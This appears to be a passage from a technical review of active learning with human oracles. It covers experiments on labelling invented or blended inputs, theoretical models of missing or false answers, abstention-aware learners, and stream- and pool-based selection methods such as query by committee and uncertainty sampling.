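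The closest modern counterpart to the 1992 experiment is *Human-in-the-Loop Mixup*, by Collins, Bhatt and colleagues (2022). Mixup is a way of training neural networks on pixel-by-pixel averages of two images. Each average gets a label in the same proportions, so an even blend of a dog and a cat counts as half dog and half cat. Collins and colleagues recruited 159 people to test whether such labels match what people see, using small, low-resolution photographs of animals and vehicles.

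One of their tasks was much like Lang and Baum's. For each of 249 pairs of photographs, the researchers prepared eleven images running from one photograph to the other in steps of 10%. Forty-five people stepped through them with the keyboard and stopped at the one they thought others would most likely see as an even mix. Another 25 people chose from all eleven at once, in shuffled order.

On average, people chose images close to the even blend, but individual choices often were not. For 101 of the 249 pairs, at least one version of the task gave a midpoint 15 percentage points or more from the even blend. This is not necessarily an error, because a dog may seem to turn into a cat at some other point. The differences between people are a bigger problem for a learner. Averaging over a group would have smoothed them out, but an algorithm that treats each click as an exact point on the boundary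 does no averaging.

In another task, 81 people saw 2,070 blends. The researchers told them which two categories each blend contained and asked them to estimate the proportions and rate their confidence. Average confidence was 0.79 for blends of 10% and 90%, 0.72 for 25% and 75%, and 0.63 for even blends. The typical estimate followed an S-shaped curve, changing slowly near the ends and quickly in the middle, consistent with other work on how people perceive categories. Estimates for some blends were very lopsided, and people judged one even blend of a bird and a cat to be 99% bird on average.

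As a blend approaches the midpoint between the two original photographs, it becomes both more artificial and closer to the boundary, so either change could explain the fall in confidence. People were also markedly less confident about blends of two photographs that earlier annotators had disagreed about than about blends of two clear ones. Blending alone can't explain this difference, because all of these images were blends.

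People had an easier task here than in a membership query, since they knew which two categories to look for. In a small follow-up, eight people spread their judgement over all ten categories in the collection, and sometimes gave weight to one that was not in the blend. A learner that allows only "dog" or "cat" as an answer would have no record that the person saw something else.

Collins and colleagues also measured how useful the answers were for training. They added the 2,070 blends to 7,000 ordinary photographs and scored how far the resulting networks' predictions were from people's labels on other photographs, with lower scores being better:

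| Training data | Score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs only | 2.02 |
| Plus blends, labelled with people's average estimates | 1.78 |
| Plus blends, labelled with the true proportions | 1.65 |
| Plus blends, labelled with people's estimates adjusted for their confidence | 1.48 |

People's estimates helped, but less than the true proportions, which can be calculated without human effort. The estimates became the most useful labels of all once the researchers accounted for how unsure people were. As far as their description shows, Lang and Baum's interface recorded a person's click but not how sure the person was.

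### Does the harm come from invention or from the boundary?

None of these experiments separately varied how artificial an input was and how close it was to the intended boundary while keeping the people and the task the same. The answer therefore has to come from comparing different studies, which together suggest a fairly clear one.

People can answer some invented queries. Wei and colleagues constructed digits that nobody had ever written, and people almost all agreed on about half of them. Invented queries become hard to judge when the method of construction makes them unrecognisable. People labelled some constructed images nearly at random, but adding a model of real handwriting was enough to make the images readable.

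Examples near the intended boundary are hard to judge even when they are not invented, as the bookends show, and making them look more natural does not remove the difficulty. In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering Human Perceptual Variability*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) generated realistic faces whose expressions a network placed between two emotions. They showed 1,678 of these faces to 66 people, who chose one of six emotions for each. Although the images were plainly faces, the vast majority drew more than one answer. The boundary may not account for all of the disagreement, because each face appeared for only a fifth of a second and nobody could answer "none of these".

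Lang and Baum's participants faced both problems. Cleaner images might well have produced better clicks, but evidence on ordinary concepts suggests that people may not have as precise a boundary as the algorithm needed.

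## Can a learner cope with wrong answers and "I don't know"?

Whether a learner can recover from a bad answer depends largely on whether the answer would change if it asked again. A person who mislabels an image by pressing the wrong key will probably get it right the next time, but a person who misreads the image, or can't read it at all, will probably give the same answer every time. An answer that stays the same is called *persistent*.

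### Asking again

Suppose that a person answers wrongly 20% of the time and that each answer is independent of the others. Bisection to an accuracy of 1/1024 needs ten correct answers, and the chance of getting them all is only 11%. If the learner asks each question fifteen times and takes the majority answer, it needs 150 answers instead of ten, but each majority is wrong only about 0.4% of the time, and the chance that all ten are correct rises to about 96%.

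Chen, Hassani and Karbasi (2016), in *Near-Optimal Active Learning of Halfspaces via Query Synthesis in the Noisy Setting*, give a more efficient method. A *halfspace* is everything on one side of a hyperplane. Their learner keeps a probability for every possible position of the boundary and asks the question that splits the total probability in half. If the error rate is ρ, each answer multiplies the probability of the positions consistent with it by 2(1 − ρ) and the probability of the others by 2ρ. In the search for θ = 0.3, a wrong "no" about 0.5 would raise the probability of the upper half from 50% to 80% when ρ is 0.2, and later answers could bring it down again. Ordinary bisection would have discarded the lower half, which contains the true value. Chen and colleagues had in mind automated experiments and attackers probing a classifier, where independent errors are more plausible than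 with people.

They also assume the same error rate for every query. But people's error rates rise towards 50% near the intended boundary, where the learner asks most of its questions. At an error rate of 45%, it takes nearly 700 repetitions to match the reliability of the fifteen above, and at 50% no number of repetitions is enough.

Repeating a question does not help against persistent errors. A person who sees a 1 where the writer meant a 7 will answer "1" fifteen times, and asking other people helps only if their mistakes differ. Angluin and colleagues point out that persistent errors are the harder case, because an answer that changes at least shows the learner that something is wrong. An algorithm that copes with persistent errors also copes with changing ones, since it can keep the first answer to each question and never ask it again.

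A learner facing persistent errors has to compare answers to related questions. For example, if everything winged and feathered belongs to a concept, then so does everything winged, feathered and large. If the learner gets a "yes" for the first description and a "no" for the second, at least one of the answers is wrong. Angluin and colleagues describe a 1995 algorithm by Dana Ron and Ronitt Rubinfeld that learns finite automata despite many random persistent errors, and they explain that such methods use groups of related queries.

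### Models of an imperfect oracle

Theorists in the 1990s proposed several models of an oracle with persistent gaps or errors. In Angluin and Slonim's *Randomly Fallible Teachers* (1994, first version 1991), the missing answers are random. In *Learning From a Consistently Ignorant Teacher* (1994), by Frazier, Goldman and colleagues, the gaps are logically consistent with what the teacher does know. In *Learning with unreliable boundary queries* (1995), by Blum, Chalasani and colleagues, bad answers occur only near the boundary. Angluin and colleagues, who cite Lang and Baum's failure as their motive, let an adversary choose which answers are bad.

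| Model | Who decides where the bad answers are | How many there may be | What the learner must get right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly missing answers (Angluin and Slonim) | Chance, with one coin flip per input | Any fixed share below 100% | Every input |
| Limited membership queries (Angluin and colleagues) | An adversary, who can only withhold answers | A bounded list of inputs | Every input, or every input except the unanswered ones |
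| Malicious membership queries (Angluin and colleagues) | An adversary, who can give false answers | A bounded list of inputs | Every input |
| Consistently ignorant teacher (Frazier and colleagues) | The gaps in the teacher's knowledge | Any number that has a compact description | Every input, including which ones the teacher can't label |
| Unreliable boundary queries (Blum and colleagues) | An adversary, within a set distance of the boundary | Every input within that distance | Nearly all real inputs |

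The results for these models are mathematical proofs rather than trials with people. Several of the models also let the learner make equivalence queries, which the oracle always answers correctly. Angluin and Slonim defend this assumption by imagining a learner that predicts the labels of naturally occurring examples. The learner always finds out the correct label eventually, and the teacher answers queries about invented examples when able to.

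### When chance decides

In Valiant's procedure, the learner shortens a description of a swan, such as "large, winged and feathered", by removing one condition at a time. To test whether "large" matters, it asks the oracle whether everything winged and feathered belongs to the concept. If the oracle replies "I don't know", the learner can't tell.

Angluin and Slonim's learner provisionally adds the unanswered description to its rule. If the description is wrong, a counterexample will eventually show that the rule accepts something it shouldn't, and the learner will delete the description. The learner also tries removing several conditions at once. If a description contains three unnecessary conditions, there are six ways to drop one or two of them, and a "yes" to any of the six lets the learner continue. When half of all answers are missing, the chance that all six go unanswered is 1/64.

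With half the answers missing, the expected number of queries for a formula with m alternatives and n variables grows as m × n², compared with m × n for an oracle that always answers. Learning from equivalence queries alone would take exponential time. With 90% missing, the method may have to remove four conditions at once, and the bound grows as m × n⁵, where n⁵ is ten billion for a hundred variables. Bshouty and Eiron later found an algorithm that stays polynomial as the share of missing answers approaches 100%, provided the share does not rise too fast (*Learning Monotone DNF from a Teacher that Almost Does Not Answer Membership*, 2002). Goldman and Mathias extended the model to formulas with negations in *Learning k-term DNF Formulas with an Incomplete Oracle*.

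A learner can also cope with some wrong answers. A person might say "no" instead of "I don't know" when they can't picture a creature. Angluin and Slonim's method needs only a small change to handle this, because every "yes" is still correct. Wrong "yes" answers are a bigger problem, because the learner may then shorten its description too much.

The model's unrealistic assumption is that the gaps are scattered evenly. Angluin and Slonim suggested that a teacher would more naturally be unsure near the border of a concept, as in handwriting recognition, but they expected a general model of this kind to be difficult to work with. They also showed how much the even scattering matters. Suppose every alternative in the concept requires both wings and feathers, and the oracle refuses to answer about anything that has both. Only a quarter of all possible inputs have both, but these include every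 positive example. The learner can never get a "yes", so its membership queries are useless and learning takes exponential time.

### When an adversary decides

The adversary in the 1997 model can choose the most damaging inputs to spoil, so Angluin and colleagues cap the number of spoiled inputs plus their total length at a limit, L. A hundred black-and-white images of 784 pixels each would count as 78,500 toward L. The learner may take longer as L grows, but only polynomially.

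When the adversary can only withhold answers, Angluin and colleagues offer two standards of success. The strict standard requires the final rule to be right about every input, while the nonstrict one lets it classify the unanswered inputs in any way. They justify the nonstrict standard with the 1992 experiment, arguing that if a person can't say whether a blur is a 5 or a 7, it doesn't matter how the rule classifies it.

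When the adversary can give false answers, only the strict standard applies. Angluin and colleagues show that monotone DNF formulas, finite automata and decision trees are still learnable. For automata and decision trees, they treat the false answers as a list of exceptions. An oracle that is wrong about five strings is accurate for a slightly different concept, which differs from the original only on those five strings. A few extra states let an automaton represent a few exceptions, so a learner for automata can learn the altered concept. Correct equivalence queries then expose the exceptions.

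False answers are at least as hard to deal with as missing ones. Any class learnable in polynomial time with false answers is also learnable with missing ones. Angluin and colleagues left the converse open, but they found a class of concepts for which false answers require far more queries.

The limit L makes the model a poor fit for the problem that inspired it. If a person were unable to judge just one in every 10^200 of the 10^236 possible black-and-white images, L would be larger than 10^36, and an algorithm with running time polynomial in L would be too slow to use. The model is better suited to an expert who can judge all but a few examples than to a person looking at blends of digits.

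### A teacher with consistent gaps

Frazier and colleagues allow far more missing answers by forbidding the teacher to reply "I don't know" to a question when the teacher's other answers imply the answer. For example, a teacher who has said that everything winged and feathered belongs to a monotone concept can't then say "I don't know" about something winged, feathered and large.

The learner must reproduce the teacher's "I don't know" responses as well as "yes" and "no". One can think of such a teacher as a committee whose members each have a definite concept in mind. The teacher says "yes" or "no" when the members all agree and "I don't know" when they disagree. In the search for a cut-off, a person who is sure below 0.27 and above 0.33 is like a committee of two, one with a cut-off at 0.27 and the other at 0.33. The learner can find both cut-offs by bisection, which takes about twice as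 many answers as finding one. These two numbers fully describe the band between them, however many unanswerable inputs it contains.

This makes the person's uncertainty part of what the learner learns, so questions in the band are no longer wasted. Frazier and colleagues show that monotone DNF formulas and boxes in several dimensions, among other classes, can still be learned. But gaps make some classes harder to learn, such as conjunctions of Horn clauses (a restricted kind of if-then rule), which become as hard as general DNF formulas. The model also requires a teacher who is consistently unsure about the same inputs, whereas the students who judged items like bookends often changed their minds within a month.

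### Unreliable answers near the boundary

The model by Blum and colleagues comes closest to describing what went wrong in 1992. It defines a *boundary region* containing every input within a distance r of the intended boundary. The oracle may give any answer inside this region but must answer correctly outside it. The edge of a concept may be fuzzy, but the model assumes that real inputs never fall inside the region. The learner can still invent a query that does, and then it may receive a false answer with no way to detect the error.

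Blum and colleagues show how to learn the intersection of two halfspaces in this setting. An input belongs to the intersection if it lies on the required side of each of two hyperplanes. Learning is difficult because a negative label doesn't show whether the input is on the wrong side of one hyperplane or both.

An earlier algorithm of Baum's dealt with this when both hyperplanes pass through the origin, by reflecting negative examples through the origin and querying the reflected points. When the hyperplanes are in arbitrary positions, the learner can instead reflect a negative example x through a positive example p. This gives the point 2p − x, which is as far from p as x is, but on the opposite side.

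As an invented illustration, let an input (x, y) belong to the concept if x > 1 and y > 1, and let r be 0.5. The learner has the positive example (2, 3) and reflects four negative examples through it:

- **(0, −1) fails both conditions.** Its reflection is (4, 7), and the oracle says "yes". This always happens to an example that fails both. The positive example is already at least r inside each boundary, and the reflection lands even further inside, where the oracle has to be right.
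- **(0, 9) fails only the condition on x.** Its reflection is (4, −3), and the oracle says "no". The learner can conclude that this example fails exactly one condition, because failing both would have produced a "yes".
- **(0, 4) also fails only the condition on x.** However, its reflection is (4, 2), and the oracle says "yes". A single "yes" is therefore ambiguous. Reflecting the same example through another positive one, (5, 2), gives (10, 0) and a "no", which settles the matter.
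- **(0, 5) has its reflection at (4, 1), exactly on the boundary.** The oracle may say anything. A "no" leads to the correct conclusion that the example fails one condition, and a "yes" only leaves the question open.

One way to complete the method is to reflect every negative example through every positive one and sort the negatives into two groups by the answers. Negatives that got at least one "no" fail exactly one condition. The product (x − 1)(y − 1) is negative for them and positive for the positive examples, so a quadratic curve separates them from the positive examples. Negatives that got only "yes" answers either fail both conditions or fail one and meet the other by a limited margin. A single straight line separates these from the positive examples, even if some of the "yes" answers came from the boundary region and were false. The learner can find the curve and the line by linear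 programming, without knowing r, and its final rule accepts an input only if it is on the same side of both as the positive examples.

The learner does not use these queries to locate the boundary, so the method has no small errors of position to magnify. This is a large improvement on bisection, but it would not have made the experiment with digits work. Suppose that white is 0 and black is 1, and that the learner reflects a 7 through a 5. A pixel that is white in the 5 and black in the 7 becomes −1, and one that is black in the 5 and white in the 7 becomes 2. No screen can show these values. If the program rounds them to the nearest shade it can display, every pixel goes back to its value in the 5. The person would see the same 5 each time and always say "yes", so the learner would learn nothing about the 7s.

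The model therefore protects the learner only from borderline inputs. It still requires correct answers everywhere outside the boundary region, including for inputs that are unrecognisable or impossible.

### Do errors on inputs that never occur matter?

The boundary model assumes that unanswerable inputs are harmless because they never occur in practice. This is true of the final rule, because if no real input falls in the boundary region, the rule's error rate doesn't depend on how it classifies that region.

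Wrong answers in a region with no real inputs can still cause errors elsewhere, depending on how far the learner extrapolates from them. For example, if the true threshold θ is 0.3 and all real inputs are below 0.2 or above 0.4, bisection will end in that gap, to within the accuracy of the search, however the oracle labels the queries there. The wrong answers therefore do no harm. But if an algorithm fits a hyperplane to nearby boundary points, wrong answers in an equally empty region can tilt the hyperplane enough to misclassify real inputs far away.

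Similarly, if the loan officer approves the impossible six-year-old applicant, a learner that weighs age against employment may become more lenient towards real young applicants.

The assumption fails when some real inputs are borderline, as hastily written digits often are. Even if only 1% of real inputs fall in the boundary region, a sample of 1,000 will contain about ten of them, and the chance that it contains none is about one in 23,000. Some of the ten may have the wrong label, and then there may be no line and curve of the right kind that fit the whole sample.

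A developer could remove the examples that people find difficult, but the finished rule would still have to label such inputs in use. This seems acceptable under the nonstrict standard of Angluin and colleagues, since no answer is wrong if nobody has a settled view. That seems right for a blend of a 5 and a 7, which nobody wrote, but it is wrong for a badly written 7 on an envelope, because the writer had a particular address in mind and the letter will go astray if the machine reads a 1. A real borderline case can therefore have a correct label that the oracle cannot supply.

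Some of the advantage of invented queries may also come from being allowed to assume things about real inputs without checking. In *Limitations of Membership Queries in Testable Learning*, Lange and Qiao (2025) studied learners that may refuse to produce a rule if the real inputs lack some expected property. If they do produce one, it must be nearly the best available, whether or not the property holds. Membership queries often speed up learning when the algorithm can take such a property for granted. Lange and Qiao show that a learner held to the stricter requirement can't use queries to run faster than one that has only random examples but may trust the assumption. Their result is about running time with correct answers, so it doesn't apply directly to the boundary model.

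### Labellers who abstain more often near the boundary

Angluin and Slonim had thought it would be difficult to work with a teacher who is less certain near the boundary, but the idea later proved workable. *Active Learning from Imperfect Labelers* (Yan, Chaudhuri and Javidi, 2016) considers an oracle that can give a wrong label or decline to answer, and that declines more often as the input approaches the boundary. The learner can then use the abstentions to locate the boundary.

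In one example, the cut-off is at 0.3 and the chance that the oracle answers is the square root of the query's distance from the cut-off. The oracle therefore answers half the time at a distance of 0.25, but only one time in ten at 0.01. The learner keeps an interval that should contain the cut-off and repeatedly asks about the points a quarter, half and three quarters of the way along. If the oracle answers significantly more often at the left-hand point than at the middle one, the cut-off must be closer to the middle one, and the learner discards the left quarter of the interval. It applies the same test on the right. It also counts the labels and uses whichever kind of evidence becomes conclusive first. The learner doesn't need to know the error or abstention rates in advance.

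Declining to answer is much less harmful than guessing. Suppose a person knows the answer with a probability equal to the query's distance from the cut-off. If they toss a coin whenever they don't know, the number of queries needed for accuracy ε grows as 1/ε². If they abstain instead, it grows as 1/ε. For ε = 1/100, that is 10,000 queries compared with 100, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Yan and colleagues explain that an abstention, unlike a wrong label, never misleads the learner. An interface that forces people to choose between "5" and "7" therefore discards useful information.

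Abstentions help only if they become noticeably more frequent towards the boundary. If a person declines to answer 68% of the time everywhere between 0.2 and 0.4, the learner can't tell from the abstentions where in that range the boundary lies, and has to rely on the labels.

Two features of the method would cause trouble with a human oracle. It queries the same three points repeatedly and treats each response as independent, so it would fail if a person always declined to label the same image. It also needs a very large number of queries in high dimensions, because it makes few assumptions about the shape of the boundary and has to search along a grid of lines. For 784 pixels and an accuracy of 0.1, the grid could need about 10^783 lines. Yan and colleagues proved that no algorithm can do much better with boundaries this general. They did not test their algorithm on people.

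*Bayesian Active Learning With Abstention Feedbacks* (2019) applies the idea to a fixed pool of unlabelled examples instead of invented inputs. The learner does not know in advance how often the labeller will decline to answer, and has to allow for this when choosing which example to ask about. In experiments with a range of abstention rates, the method was useful compared with learning from random examples and with ordinary active learning.

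## How do stream-based and pool-based learners avoid the problem?

Stream-based and pool-based learners query only inputs that already exist. The person labelling them sees digits that somebody wrote or headlines that a journalist composed, rather than blends computed by an algorithm. However, the learner can't query arbitrary points, and it needs a way to pick the useful inputs from those available. Researchers worked out the basic methods in the early 1990s, around the time of Lang and Baum's experiment.

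### Asking only where the remaining hypotheses disagree

In Valiant's protocol, a call to EXAMPLES returns an input whose label the learner already knows. Cohn, Atlas and Ladner (1994), in *Improving Generalization with Active Learning*, split this into two steps. Their learner first draws an unlabelled input from the setting where people will use the rule, then decides whether to request its label. They called the method *selective sampling* and suggested it for problems such as speech recognition, where unlabelled recordings are plentiful.

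The decision depends on the *version space*, the set of all hypotheses (candidate rules) that fit every label so far. If they all give a new input the same label, its label is already determined, and the learner discards the input. If any two of them disagree, the input is in the *region of uncertainty*, and the learner requests its label, which always eliminates at least one hypothesis.

Take the search for the cut-off θ = 0.3 again, and suppose that the learner has a "no" for 0.2 and a "yes" for 0.6. Every cut-off between these two numbers is still possible. The stream then delivers four inputs:

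1. The learner discards 0.85, because every remaining cut-off makes it a "yes".
2. It discards 0.1, which can only be a "no".
3. It asks about 0.45 and hears "yes", so the cut-off must be between 0.2 and 0.45.
4. It discards 0.5, although it would have asked about this number one step earlier.

If the inputs are evenly spread, about one in four is now worth a label. Once the region has shrunk to a width of 0.01, only one in a hundred is. The learner therefore saves labels by looking at many more unlabelled inputs.

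The share of the stream that falls in the region of uncertainty also limits the learner's error. Any hypothesis that fits the labels can be wrong only inside the region, so if 1% of real inputs fall there, its error is at most 1%. This assumes that the labels are correct and that the true concept is one of the hypotheses.

The region of uncertainty for a digit recogniser would include many blends and speckled images, since hypotheses that classify real digits the same way can easily classify these differently. The learner never queries them because they never appear in the stream. Cohn and colleagues had a related reason for filtering, which was that a learner that picks points freely, without knowing the input distribution, may concentrate on inputs that rarely occur in practice.

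### Approximating the disagreement with two networks

A learner can easily track every possible cut-off, but a neural network can fit the same labels with a huge number of weight settings. Cohn and colleagues showed that a learner can miss part of the target concept if it takes the shortcut of training one network and requesting labels for the inputs that network scores between 0.1 and 0.9, where 0 means a definite no and 1 a definite yes. Their target concept consisted of two separate triangles, and in one case the initial random sample contained no positive example from the triangle on the right. The network confidently labelled that whole side negative. After ten rounds of queries, all concentrated around the left triangle, it still had not found the other one.

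They therefore trained two networks on the same labelled examples. The "most specific" network labels as little as possible positive, and the "most general" network labels as much as possible positive. To produce the specific network, the algorithm draws extra unlabelled inputs and trains the network to treat them as negative. It reduces the influence of these made-up labels as the network gets better at fitting the real ones. It trains the general network in the same way, but with positive made-up labels. The learner then requests a label only when the two networks disagree. In the triangle problem, they should disagree about the unexplored right-hand side, so the learner will request labels there.

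In one test, Cohn and colleagues used a concept with a single threshold unit and 25 inputs. The curves they fitted to the results imply an error of about 4% after 150 selected labels, compared with about 13% after 150 random ones. The gain was smaller on a more practical problem, predicting whether an electrical power system is secure or at risk of overload. The learner started with 500 random examples and selected 2,000 more in a single batch. Its networks then misclassified 4.21% of 14,979 test cases, compared with 4.82% for networks trained on 2,500 random examples. Using a single batch probably reduced the benefit, because smaller and more frequent batches gave lower errors in the threshold test.

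The labels for the power system came from solving equations, and no person judged any of the inputs in these tests. The results therefore show that selection can reduce the number of labels needed, but they don't show how well people answer.

Cohn and colleagues also warned that the method may not help a network with many hidden units until the network has nearly learned the concept. Before then, the hypotheses that fit the labels may disagree about almost every input, so the learner would request a label for almost every input, as it would with random examples.

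### Query by committee

Selective sampling treats all disagreements alike, even if only one extreme hypothesis differs from the rest. *Query by committee*, which Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky proposed in 1992, favours inputs that divide the hypotheses more evenly. Freund, Seung and colleagues, in *Information, prediction, and query by committee*, analysed a version with two committee members:

1. The learner draws an unlabelled input from the stream.
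2. It picks two hypotheses at random from the version space.
3. If the two give different labels, the learner requests the true label. Otherwise it discards the input.

If a share p of the version space labels the input positive, two hypotheses drawn from it at random disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). Suppose every cut-off between 0.2 and 0.6 is equally likely. Selective sampling would query both of the inputs 0.4 and 0.22. The input 0.4 divides the cut-offs in half, so this learner requests its label 50% of the time. The input 0.22 separates only 5% of them from the rest, so this learner requests its label 9.5% of the time.

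An answer that rules out half of the possibilities provides one bit of information, the most that a yes-or-no answer can provide on average. Freund and colleagues calculated that the committee's queries provide about 0.84 bits on average in the search for a cut-off. For a class of concepts with flat boundaries, they proved that the average is at least 0.672 bits per query in any number of dimensions, under certain assumptions about how the boundaries and inputs are distributed.

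This bound implies that the error falls exponentially with the number of queries. The total information in the labels of the first m inputs grows only as the logarithm of m, and each query supplies at least 0.672 bits on average, so the number of queries can't grow faster than logarithmically either. Going from a thousand inputs to a million would roughly double the number of labels requested, so the learner must skip longer and longer runs of inputs. It skips an input when two random hypotheses from the version space agree on the label. In this model, the true concept is also equivalent to a random draw from the version space, so a random hypothesis is as likely to disagree with the truth as with another random hypothesis. The error rate therefore falls as disagreements become rarer.

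Freund and colleagues also gave an example in which informative questions leave the learner with a large error. There are two cut-offs, and each input concerns one or the other with equal probability. A learner that constructs its own questions and can ask ten could use them all to bisect the interval for the first cut-off. Every answer would provide a full bit, but none would give any information about the second cut-off, so the error would fall only from 33% to about 17%. Five questions about each cut-off would bring it down to about 1%. A learner that invents questions could alternate between the two, but it would need the information that both kinds of input matter. A stream contains both kinds, so the learner gets this information without requesting any labels.

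These guarantees depend on correct labels. As in bisection, a single wrong label can make either method permanently discard the true concept. *Agnostic Active Learning* (Balcan, Beygelzimer and Langford, 2006) made selective sampling more robust. Its learner requests labels for a batch of inputs from the region of uncertainty before it discards anything. It then calculates a range for each hypothesis's error rate and drops a hypothesis only if the lower end of its range is above the upper end of another's. This requires more labels per round, but one wrong label can no longer eliminate a good hypothesis.

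### Choosing the least certain item in a pool

A learner with a pool can compare all its inputs and pick the best. Lewis and Gale (1994) did this with news stories in *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*. They were interested in rare categories, for which random examples are especially wasteful. If one story in a thousand belongs to a category, a random sample of 500 will contain no member of it about 61% of the time.

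Their method, *uncertainty sampling*, repeats the same loop for as long as the person is willing to label:

1. The current classifier estimates, for every unlabelled text, the probability that it belongs to the category.
2. The learner selects a few texts whose probabilities are closest to 0.5, half of them above and half below.
3. The person labels these texts.
4. The learner trains a new classifier on all the labels so far.

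Suppose the category is "bonds as investments", the pool contains five headlines, and the learner selects two per round. So far, the classifier has learned mainly that the word "bond" suggests a headline belongs to the category.

| Headline | Estimated probability | Distance from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury cuts rate on savings bonds | 0.96 | 0.46 |
| Judge sets bond for fraud suspect | 0.58 | 0.08 |
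| Investors snap up city's new debt | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Airline reports record losses | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Senator wins charity marathon | 0.02 | 0.48 |

The learner selects the headlines about the judge and the investors. The person answers "no" to the first, since bail is not an investment, and "yes" to the second. The new classifier gives less weight to "bond" when it appears near "judge" and more weight to "investors" and "debt". It then recalculates the probabilities for the three remaining headlines, and the next round begins. Both questions were ideal because they were hard for the classifier but easy for the person.

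A common alternative at the time was to ask about the texts most likely to belong to the category. Here, that would have meant asking about savings bonds, which the classifier already labeled correctly.

Lewis and Gale tested the method on ten categories of Associated Press headlines, drawing from a pool of 319,463. Each run started with three positive examples and added 996 selected headlines, four at a time. They scored each classifier from 0 to 1, combining the share of a category's headlines it found with the share of its finds that were correct. For the bonds category, the average score was 0.636 with 999 labels. Selecting the headlines most likely to belong to the category instead gave 0.541, and training on the entire labelled pool gave 0.509. In some categories, random sampling needed 500 times as many labels to reach the same score.

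In six of the ten categories, training on 999 labels surprisingly gave better results than training on 319,463. Lewis and Gale suspected that their method of choosing which words to use as evidence worked badly with large training sets, so a better classifier might have narrowed the gap. The labels came from a program, not a live annotator. It looked them up in the keywords attached to each story, which were crude and put an obituary of an ornithologist named James Bond in the bonds category. As with the power system, the experiment measured how many fewer labels the learner needed but did not test whether people could answer the questions.

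### How much did the 1992 failure have to do with it?

The dates and the reasons that researchers gave at the time suggest that the turn to real examples had a more complicated history than Settles's survey implies. Settles gives the impression that researchers made the change because Lang and Baum's method had failed. He describes the hybrid characters of 1992, adds that invented text or speech might be gibberish, and then writes that the stream-based and pool-based scenarios "have been proposed to address these limitations".

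| Date | Event | Reason given for using real inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Cohn and colleagues publish a first version of selective sampling | In the 1994 version, that unlabelled inputs can be cheap and that chosen points may not reflect the real distribution |
| 1992 | Lang and Baum report their experiment with a person | |
| Early 1990s | Freund and colleagues analyse query by committee | Constructed inputs carry no information about the distribution, and unlabelled inputs can be cheap |
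| 1994 | Lewis and Gale introduce uncertainty sampling for text | Text is cheap, and a person probably couldn't interpret text that an algorithm had made up |
| 2006 | Balcan and colleagues publish their robust version of selective sampling | Labels are expensive, and hired people have difficulty labelling synthetic examples |

Selective sampling came before the 1992 experiment, so it can't have been a response to it. Even in their 1994 article, Cohn and colleagues discuss only Baum and Lang's earlier work, which used a program as the oracle, and they describe that work as a way to reduce the computation needed to train a network. Freund and colleagues, who credit Cohn's group with the idea of filtering, were also concerned with the input distribution and the price of labels. These concerns would apply even if people could label every blend perfectly.

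Lewis and Gale come closest to the usual story, since they did worry about what a person could understand. But they cite neither Baum nor Lang, and they present the difficulty as a prediction about text rather than an experimental result. They could have reached this prediction by looking at what a program would produce if it put words together to suit a classifier. They may still have known about the experiment without citing it.

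The failure seems to have mattered more to later researchers, who already had both approaches available. Balcan and colleagues cite Baum when explaining why invented queries are a problem in several applications. Bary describes moving to streams and pools as the most common response to unnatural queries. The experiment therefore helps explain why many researchers stayed with real examples, but not where the methods came from. By the time the survey appeared, choosing queries from real examples, a method developed largely to reduce the number of labels needed, had also become the standard response to unreadable queries.

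### Pools contain unanswerable items too

People can't always label real inputs. A post office scanner produces smudges and misaligned images as well as digits, and some of the digits are badly written. A learner that picks items at random will select these about as often as they occur. One that picks the items it is least certain about may select them much more often, because a classifier is likely to be uncertain about an image unlike those it was trained on. Balcan and colleagues call most active learning strategies "noise seeking" because, like bisection, they select the inputs whose labels are least reliable.

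Mazzoni, Wagstaff and Burl, in *Active Learning with Irrelevant Examples*, measured the effect by allowing "irrelevant" as an answer. In one test, the learner had to distinguish 1s from 7s using a pool of 100 images of each, mixed with 800 images of other digits. If it selected a 3, it used up a query and learned nothing about the task. They compared random selection with several active methods and averaged each learner's accuracy over 200 queries:

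| How the learner chose items | Average accuracy | With a relevance classifier |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 87.1% | |
| Closest to the learned boundary | 88.0% | 88.0% |
| Close to the boundary and unlike earlier choices | 89.4% | 90.5% |
| Greatest expected separation between 1s and 7s, whichever label came back | 54.0% | 65.0% |

The method that chose items closest to the boundary tended to select more irrelevant items than chance would predict, but it still did slightly better than random selection on these digits. It did slightly worse than random selection on satellite images, where the learner had to tell cloudy pixels from clear ones and dusty pixels were irrelevant.

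Mazzoni and colleagues proposed the relevance classifier in the right-hand column as a remedy. The learner trains this second classifier to distinguish the items that the person rejected from those the person labeled. It then multiplies each item's usefulness score by the estimated probability that the item is relevant. An item with a usefulness of 0.9 and a relevance of 0.2 scores 0.18, so it ranks below one with a usefulness of 0.6 and a relevance of 0.9, which scores 0.54. This method works only as well as the second classifier, which learned slowly on the digits because 80% of the pool was irrelevant. Treating "irrelevant" as a third category to learn was worse, with an average accuracy of 73.2%, because the learner used many of its queries to learn what irrelevant items look like.

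Removing the bad items in advance would defeat the purpose, since somebody would have to look at the whole pool. But the expert needs a way to reject them. NASA Tech Briefs (2009), describing the same method, points out that a smudge wastes the expert's time if they can reject it and produces a wrong label if they have to choose a digit.

The other digits in this test were legible, so a person could have named them. In *Active Learning and Discovery of Object Categories*, Käding, Freytag and colleagues (2015) looked at items that nobody could name. Their example is a program that cuts a photograph of an office into pieces for an annotator to name. Some pieces show a laptop or a cup, but others show part of the background or an object that the annotator doesn't recognise.

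In their simplest experiment, Käding and colleagues added images that people could not name to a pool of handwritten digits by shuffling the pixels of every second image. The learner started with five examples each of only two digits and had to learn the other eight through its queries. After 100 queries, random selection had reached 87.27% accuracy, while a form of uncertainty sampling had reached only 24.94%. A learner that predicts only two of ten equally common digits can score at most 20%, so uncertainty sampling had barely improved on its starting point. Käding and colleagues report that it used most of its queries on the shuffled images.

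These images resemble the speckle that a learner might produce by inventing its own queries. A pool therefore protects a learner from unrecognisable inputs only if the pool contains few of them or the selection method avoids them. Few real collections contain so much noise, but similar problems appeared in a more realistic experiment. When the researchers mixed photographs of 400 unfamiliar people into a pool of faces, the same form of uncertainty sampling reached 34.74%, compared with 62.01% for random selection. The result depends a good deal on how the learner measures uncertainty, since another form of uncertainty sampling, which looks for items whose two most likely labels are nearly tied, reached 80.58%.

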